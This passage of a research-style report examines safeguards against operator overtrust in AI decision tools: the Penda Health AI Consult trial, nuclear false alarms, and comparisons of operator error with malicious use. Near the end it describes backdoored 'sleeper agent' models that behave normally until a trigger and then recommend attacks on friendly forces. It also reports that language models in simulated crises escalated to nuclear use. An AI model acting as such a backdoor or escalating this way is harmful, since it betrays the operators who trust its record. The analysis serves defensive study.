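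Requiring a written response to each warning did not help. People who had to write one followed 63.0% of the recommendations, not significantly different from people who only saw the warnings or people who saw none. Four-fifths of all participants never flagged a manipulative message, so the warnings seem to have changed people's choices without making them better at recognising manipulation.

The approach may not work for errors that don't involve flattery. A program can detect flattery from the wording, but to detect a wrong diagnosis it would need more information about the patient's illness than the first program had.

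An easier change is to present the output as information instead of an instruction. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged features of the case, their decisions remained unbiased.

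This change adds no extra step, and it worked in the kind of decision where Vejandla's forcing designs failed. But the flags worked because people kept deciding as they would have alone. If people were often wrong by themselves and the software was usually right, flags this easy to disregard might not help much.

### Second readers

A second reader helps most when they have not seen the software's answer. Suppose the software rates a tumour as benign and each radiologist has a 30% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 9%. If both see the benign rating first and tend to defer to it on the same scans, that chance could be close to 30%. Adding a second person did little to prevent errors at ETS or in Skitka's flight simulator.

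Independent reading takes up another specialist's time. The Swedish screening trial reduced this extra work by using software to select which mammograms needed two readers, but if the software wrongly classifies a mammogram with a tumour as low-risk, only one specialist may read it.

### Alert limits and alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many unimportant ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clinic visits involve a dangerous mistake. With a strict threshold, the software raises 60 alerts, 30 of which flag real mistakes. With a loose threshold, it raises 400 alerts, 45 of which flag real mistakes. If clinicians act on 80% of the correct alerts under the strict threshold, but only 40% under the loose one because alerts are so frequent, the strict threshold prevents 24 mistakes and the loose one prevents 18.

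The timing and appearance of warnings also affect whether people heed them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which people disregarded warnings more often when the warnings interrupted another task, and much less often when they came at a better moment. People also stop noticing a warning they see repeatedly, though changing its appearance slows this down. In computer security research, designs that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. A hospital could block actions only for its most serious alerts, since staff would lose patience if every minor alert did so.

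### Traffic-light alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, an assistant that Penda built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and added to its electronic records.

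When a clinician finishes an entry such as a diagnosis or a prescription, AI Consult reviews the record so far and shows one of three signals:

- A green tick means that it has no concerns.
- A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- A red pop-up means a serious concern. The clinician must acknowledge it before going on but may still leave the decision unchanged.

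The clinician always answers first, and the software critiques that answer instead of proposing its own. This avoids the extra step that makes cognitive forcing unpopular.

Penda reached this design by trial and error. An earlier version gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Missing vital signs always raised a red alert, but Penda relaxed the threshold for gaps in the patient's history because those alerts came up so often. Penda later added the green tick because clinicians were waiting in case an alert appeared.

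From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. For the clinicians without it, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown.

At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician had the tool. In March, Penda began to promote the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained its strengths and limits, coaches contacted clinicians who ignored it, and everyone with the tool learned how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

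Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after active rollout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (not significant) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (not significant) | 12.7% |

After the rollout, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error per 18 visits and one treatment error per 14 visits. That implies that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

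The active rollout probably explains some of the improvement, but not necessarily all of it. During the first month, Penda also improved the prompts and fixed a fault that had delayed the alerts. Clinicians had more time to get used to the tool, too.

### What the Penda study could not measure

The raters saw only written records. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. This matters most for history-taking, because the raters couldn't distinguish a question the clinician didn't record from one the clinician never asked. The raters also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors.

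The median visit was longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. If consultations filled an eight-hour shift, a clinician would see 29 patients instead of 37. A clinic with a long queue would have to weigh the errors the tool prevents against seeing fewer patients.

The study did not show that the tool improved patients' recovery. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call, and the study was too small to detect a difference of this size. Patients' reports are also an imperfect measure of care. Patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to look for treatment elsewhere, perhaps because they had come hoping for medicine.

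Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had created a new risk. That is reassuring about obvious harm, but raters found treatment errors in about half of all visits, so the reporting system would miss most of the harm from bad advice. One report concerned an infant with a fever and low oxygen who died after the tool had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen. The clinician may not have seen them, because red alerts were not yet reliably visible.

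Korom and colleagues did not measure automation bias, or how often clinicians followed the tool when it was wrong. Their figures suggest that it was wrong fairly often. Of the visits that ended with a green tick for diagnosis, 20.5% had a diagnostic error, and of those that ended with a green tick for treatment, 33.6% had a treatment error. A tick might lead a clinician to stop looking for problems, which would be an omission error.

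Red alerts could also be wrong. The raters found a diagnostic error in only 46.2% of visits where a clinician left a red alert about the diagnosis unresolved. Penda nevertheless ranked clinicians by how many red alerts they left unresolved, which rewarded them for resolving alerts whether or not the alerts were right. A fairer measure would have counted only alerts that a reviewer had confirmed. The pressure to resolve alerts still seems to have helped on balance, since errors fell overall.

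The study also offers some evidence against deskilling. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool and hardly changed among those who didn't. Clinicians seem to have learned to avoid mistakes before the tool flagged them, although they may partly have learned to write notes that didn't trigger a red response. The study didn't test whether the improvement lasted after the tool was removed.

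OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The organisation studied was also unusually well prepared, having used electronic decision aids for years. A hospital that bought similar software and simply switched it on might get results closer to those of the first month.

### How strong the evidence is for each safeguard

| Safeguard | Best type of evidence | Result | Main cost |
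| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiered alerts with active rollout | Live use (Korom and colleagues) | Fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment; no clear change in patients' recovery | Longer visits |
| Second readers | Live use, as part of the Swedish screening trial | Good results overall, but the second reader's share is unknown | Specialists' time |
| Neutral flags instead of recommendations | Professionals in simulation | Removed the influence of a biased AI | May weaken good advice too |
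| Explanations | Professionals in simulation | Help when they make checking easy; can increase trust in wrong advice | Reading time |
| Links to sources | Professionals in simulation, for added detail only | More approvals of software's proposals; effect on errors unknown | May reassure people who don't click |
| Displays of uncertainty and general warnings | Professionals in simulation for displays; laboratory for warnings | Warnings reduced the bias that volunteers picked up from an AI | Less checking of confident errors |
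| Cognitive forcing, including answering first | Laboratory | Reduced overreliance in one experiment, failed in another, unclear in a third | Time, dislike and lost benefit from good advice |
| Warnings at the moment of steering | Laboratory (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | Less compliance with manipulative advice | Needs a second program that recognises the problem |

None of the studies behind these grades tested tiered alerts, displays of uncertainty or neutral flags on people who choose targets, analyse intelligence or investigate crimes. None tested forcing as a deliberate safeguard on them either, although the West Point cadets mostly gave their own answer before seeing the advice. The experiment on mental health crises came closest to policing, but its participants were clinicians and members of the public. Extra source detail is the exception in targeting, because Israeli personnel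 did see it.

Penda's silent mode would suit a test in these fields. A police force could set its face-recognition software to prompt a randomly chosen half of its detectives for evidence of where the suspect was at the time of the crime. For the other half, the software would only record when the prompt would have appeared. The force could then count how often detectives in each group checked an alibi before asking for a warrant, and how many of their arrests later turned out to be mistaken.

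## How to weigh operator error against malicious use

The errors described so far each killed at most a few hundred people, including the 290 aboard Iran Air Flight 655 and the more than 150 at the school in Minab. Developers who prioritize preventing malicious use worry about thousands or millions of deaths. Well-meaning operators could cause harm on that scale if they acted on a false warning of nuclear attack, if thousands of them accepted the same model's mistake, or if enough small errors added up. False nuclear warnings have the best-documented near misses, because computers have falsely reported missile attacks several times.

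### Nuclear false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Software that simulated such an attack had somehow fed its output into the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Robert Gates, later the US defence secretary, on what followed. An aide woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when the aide called again to say other warning systems showed no launches.

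Commanders quickly recognized the alarm as false because they did not depend on NORAD's display alone. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of government memos, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, also received data directly from the sensors. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but working radars detected none. Officers noticed such contradictions within a minute and ruled the warning false in under six minutes.

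In June 1980, evidence that a missile warning was false took longer to end the alert. A faulty 46-cent chip made NORAD's computer report 2 and then 200 missiles, and SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Within about three minutes NORAD reported that no sensor had detected an attack, but false numbers kept appearing. Officers called a higher-level emergency conference although they were already convinced the data were wrong, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes. Three days later the fault recurred, and SAC crews started their engines again.

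In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because he doubted the satellite technology and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Ground radar showed nothing unusual. Several higher levels of command would also have assessed the alarm, though Petrov often gets the credit for saving the world. Soviet plans at the time called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded before retaliating.

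Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" would stop a false warning from leading to catastrophe. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night, or a serious crisis had been under way, officers might have launched the bombers or done worse. The good outcomes are also weak evidence, because even if one such alarm in ten led to war, all four alarms would end safely 66% of the time.

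*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. A government that is sure of this ability can wait for better evidence before acting. Being able to wait probably protects it more than training officers to question what their screens show.

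### What AI could change

Modern AI played no part in those alarms. The United States is now modernising its nuclear command systems, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that AI could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. AI might help an officer notice sooner that the radars contradict the satellites, but it could also hide the contradiction by combining both feeds into a single figure, such as a 67% chance of attack. The officer could then no longer compare the feeds as officers did in 1979. Displaying each sensor's data beside the combined estimate would preserve that check.

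Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information and speed up escalation. These scenarios are hypothetical, but a related near miss may already have happened. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, discusses a September CNN report about false AI intelligence and a Chinese ship during the American war with Iran, and argues that the incident shows the limits of relying on a human in the loop. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons, but a leader who launched them on an AI's advice would not break that agreement.

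### Experiments on crisis decisions

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* reports a student experiment that tested this directly. The 113 participants, most without relevant expertise, faced five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had under two minutes to weigh 25 warning signs and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the last one, the signs suggested a low risk, but some participants also saw what they believed was an AI's assessment, which put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

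Among people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those without AI and 9.1% of those who had earlier seen the AI make one obvious mistake. These percentages are consistent with groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, so the reliable AI could plausibly have raised the launch rate by anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points.

The experiment suggests that wrong advice can make people more willing to launch, but it doesn't show that a president would behave this way. No group received the same advice from a human, so some of the effect may be ordinary persuasion. The last crisis also contained no correct warning, so it can't show whether seeing the AI fail would make people dismiss a real attack. Tao adds that real officers might check more because the stakes are higher, or defer more after months of good experience.

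More experienced people took part in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, but they had no AI adviser. In these 2023 wargames, 29 players with at least ten years in national security faced a nuclear-armed rival. Players who knew how much AI the rival used did not choose significantly different strategies from those who didn't, though such a small game could miss a moderate effect. Some players worried that the rival's automated warning system would mistake extra surveillance for deliberate escalation, an error that could start a war.

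*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 simulated nuclear crises in which three language models played the leaders against one another. None of the models ever made a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne also included random accidents that made a move more aggressive than the model had chosen, and the opposing model was not told. Two of these accidents turned GPT-5.2's already extreme choices into all-out nuclear war.

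The results may depend on the rules of the game. League and Dawson (2026) found in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that models avoided war in two versions of a border crisis. In a third version, which gave one side an explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and could not tell why their results differed from Payne's.

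Games between AI models can indicate what advice a leader might receive in a crisis, but not whether the leader would take it. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) therefore proposes repeated wargames that compare human players with and without AI support.

### One error in thousands of places

Suppose 3,000 hospitals use the same prescribing assistant, and an update makes it recommend a dangerous dose for one patient per hospital each week. If doctors accept half of those recommendations and nobody notices for eight weeks, 12,000 patients receive a dangerous dose, which is more than any single doctor could harm by misremembering a dose.

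This scenario is hypothetical, but parts of it have happened. The ETS voice software led to thousands of wrongly handled visa cases, and hundreds of hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before its first independent evaluation. Neither case is evidence of deaths on a catastrophic scale. But a single error could now reach many more people. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. If one in a million of them received and followed the same dangerous answer, that would be 700 people a week.

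Asking the same model again would not reveal the error. League and Dawson point out that every copy of a model has the same biases, so a thousand runs measure its behaviour precisely without showing whether it is right. A hospital that checks one copy's answer against another's may mostly become more confident in a wrong answer.

### Small errors that add up

Unrelated errors could also cause thousands of deaths. If 10,000 hospitals each accepted 400 wrong recommendations a year, and one in 1,000 of those was fatal, 4,000 people would die. That would meet the threshold of "thousands of people" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, even though each hospital would lose at most one patient in most years.

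Nobody has shown that operator error with AI decision-support tools is causing deaths in hospitals, and such deaths would count against the tools only if the tools caused a net increase in deaths. Harm that accumulates slowly leaves time to change course, unlike a nuclear launch. But someone would first have to combine the hospitals' records, because one death a year would be too few for any single hospital to notice a pattern.

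### A worked comparison

In a hypothetical example, a tool makes 100,000 recommendations a year, and 2% of them are wrong. Operators accept 20% of the wrong ones, which makes 400 accepted errors. Attackers try to misuse the tool five times that year, each with a 10% chance of success, for an expected 0.5 successful attacks. Misuse then causes more expected harm only if one successful attack is worse than 800 accepted errors.

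| Assumptions | Accepted errors | Expected successful attacks | Ordinary errors that one attack must outweigh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original numbers | 400 | 0.5 | 800 |
| Operators accept 60% of wrong advice | 1,200 | 0.5 | 2,400 |
| Tool is wrong 0.5% of the time | 100 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Tool is wrong 0.5% of the time, but operators accept 60% of wrong advice | 300 | 0.5 | 600 |
| Each attack has a 1% chance of success | 400 | 0.05 | 8,000 |
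| Attackers try 50 times | 400 | 5 | 80 |

The harm from 800 errors depends on how serious an ordinary error is. If one in 100 kills someone, 800 errors cause eight deaths, so an attack that killed more than eight people would be worse. But an attack that could kill far more people would probably be much less likely to succeed. If the chance of a successful attack were 1 in 100,000 a year, the attack would have to kill more than 400,000 people to outweigh the four deaths a year from accepted errors.

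Operators would have made some of the 400 errors even without the tool. In the Madrid consultations, seeing the assistant's wrong suggestion seemed to account for only about 30% of the cases in which doctors agreed with it. If the same proportion applied here, the tool would have caused about 120 of the 400 errors, and an attack would have to be worse than about 240 ordinary errors.

The tool may also prevent other errors. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the best of several AI tools made fewer errors than military professionals. That is a reason to use a good tool, but someone deciding where to add safeguards should still count the wrong recommendations that operators accept, because a better check might catch them.

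Incident counts such as CSET's aren't enough to weigh operator error against malicious use, because they don't show how many wrong recommendations people accepted or how many attacks failed.

### When errors come together

If the 400 errors are independent, the yearly total hardly varies, and the worst year in twenty would typically have about 440. Now suppose the tool is wrong 1% of the time in nineteen years out of twenty, but a bad update makes it wrong 21% of the time in the other year. The averages are still a 2% error rate and 400 accepted errors a year, but operators accept 200 errors in a normal year and 4,200 in the bad one.

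A hospital that could treat 400 injured patients over a year might be unable to treat 4,200. But a sudden jump in errors is easier to notice. If staff withdrew the update after a month, the bad year would have only about 530 accepted errors. Fast detection therefore helps much more when errors share a cause.

Attacks can share a cause as well. If the five attacks are independent, there is an 8% chance that two or more succeed. If they all rely on the same flaw in the tool's defences, there is a 10% chance that all five succeed and a 90% chance that none does. The average is still 0.5 successful attacks a year, but the worst year has five.

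### What extra effort achieves

Even if misuse causes more expected harm than operator error, spending money on operators may prevent more harm than spending it on defenses against attacks. Suppose one successful attack is as bad as 1,000 ordinary errors. The expected harm from misuse then equals 500 errors a year, compared with 400 from operators. If a million dollars could either cut accepted errors from 400 to 300 or reduce each attack's chance of success from 10% to 9%, spending it on operators would prevent 100 errors, while spending it on defenses would prevent the equivalent of 50.

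Preventing malicious use can sometimes do more good than reducing operator error. If a hospital already has careful reviewers, another training course might prevent only five errors, while a simple password rule might stop most outsiders.

Much of the money for preventing operator error can't be moved to preventing malicious use, or the reverse. A hospital can hire a second person to read scans, and a chatbot's developer can block requests for instructions on making a pathogen, but neither can do the other's work. Giving the two threats equal weight in a threat model therefore means that each organisation looks for the errors and attacks it can prevent, even if it doesn't spend equally on both.

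Developers do have some cheap ways to help operators, such as changing how a model displays uncertainty for every customer at once.

### Which defences stop whom

| Defence | Effect on well-meaning operators | Effect on malicious users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logging | Reveals repeated errors afterwards, if someone reads the logs | Helps investigators trace attacks and may deter insiders |
| Access limits | Stop untrained staff and some curious use, but not overtrust by authorised staff | Stop many outsiders, but not insiders or people with stolen accounts |
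| Staged release | Exposes common errors while few people are at risk | Gives fewer attackers early access, though patient ones can wait |
| Filters for harmful intent | Almost none | Block dangerous requests that they recognise |
| Second review | Catches errors if the reviewer judges independently | Forces an insider to deceive or recruit someone else |

Most of these defences can address both operator error and malicious use, but only if organisations set them up to do so. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, argues that monitoring users for misuse and monitoring AI systems for misaligned behaviour require much of the same infrastructure. The argument partly extends to operator error, since the system that records a suspicious request could also record that a doctor accepted a diagnosis after two seconds. But investigators would have to look for different patterns, because a single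 strange request may reveal an attacker, while overtrust may show up only across hundreds of ordinary-looking approvals. Attackers, unlike operators who make honest mistakes, will also try to avoid whatever triggers an investigation.

A second AI may not be an independent reviewer either. Tao also ran the North Korea experiment on GPT-4, now an old model. It launched in none of ten runs without an AI assessment, but in four of ten after seeing the wrong one. A second reviewer, human or AI, should therefore see the evidence before seeing the first answer.

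Some measures that help well-meaning operators avoid errors also make malicious users more dangerous. Radiologists need a list of the scanners whose images the software reads badly, but a fraudulent clinic owner could use the same list to choose a scanner. The software's maker could give the list only to verified hospitals, or program the software to reject images from those scanners.

### Attackers who exploit an operator's trust

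An attacker who can corrupt what an honest operator sees doesn't have to use the tool themselves. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally until a particular trigger appears. A targeting system altered in this way could perform well for months and then recommend an attack on friendly forces. Its good record would make officers less likely to check the recommendation.

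Reducing overtrust would then reduce both kinds of harm. In the invented comparison, suppose each attack's 10% chance of success is the product of a 50% chance of planting a false recommendation and a 20% chance that the operator accepts it. If better checking made operators accept half as many false recommendations, accepted errors would fall from 400 to 200 and expected successful attacks from 0.5 to 0.25.

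Attacks might fall by less than errors, because an attacker can choose a false recommendation that the operator already expects. An officer waiting for an enemy convoy will probably question a fake convoy less than a random software error. Checks that use separate evidence are harder to exploit this way. After the 1980 false alarms, a Senate report raised the possibility that an adversary could feed false data into the warning system to cause confusion. The direct sensor feeds that exposed the 1979 error would make such an attack harder, because the adversary would also have to fake the satellite and radar data.
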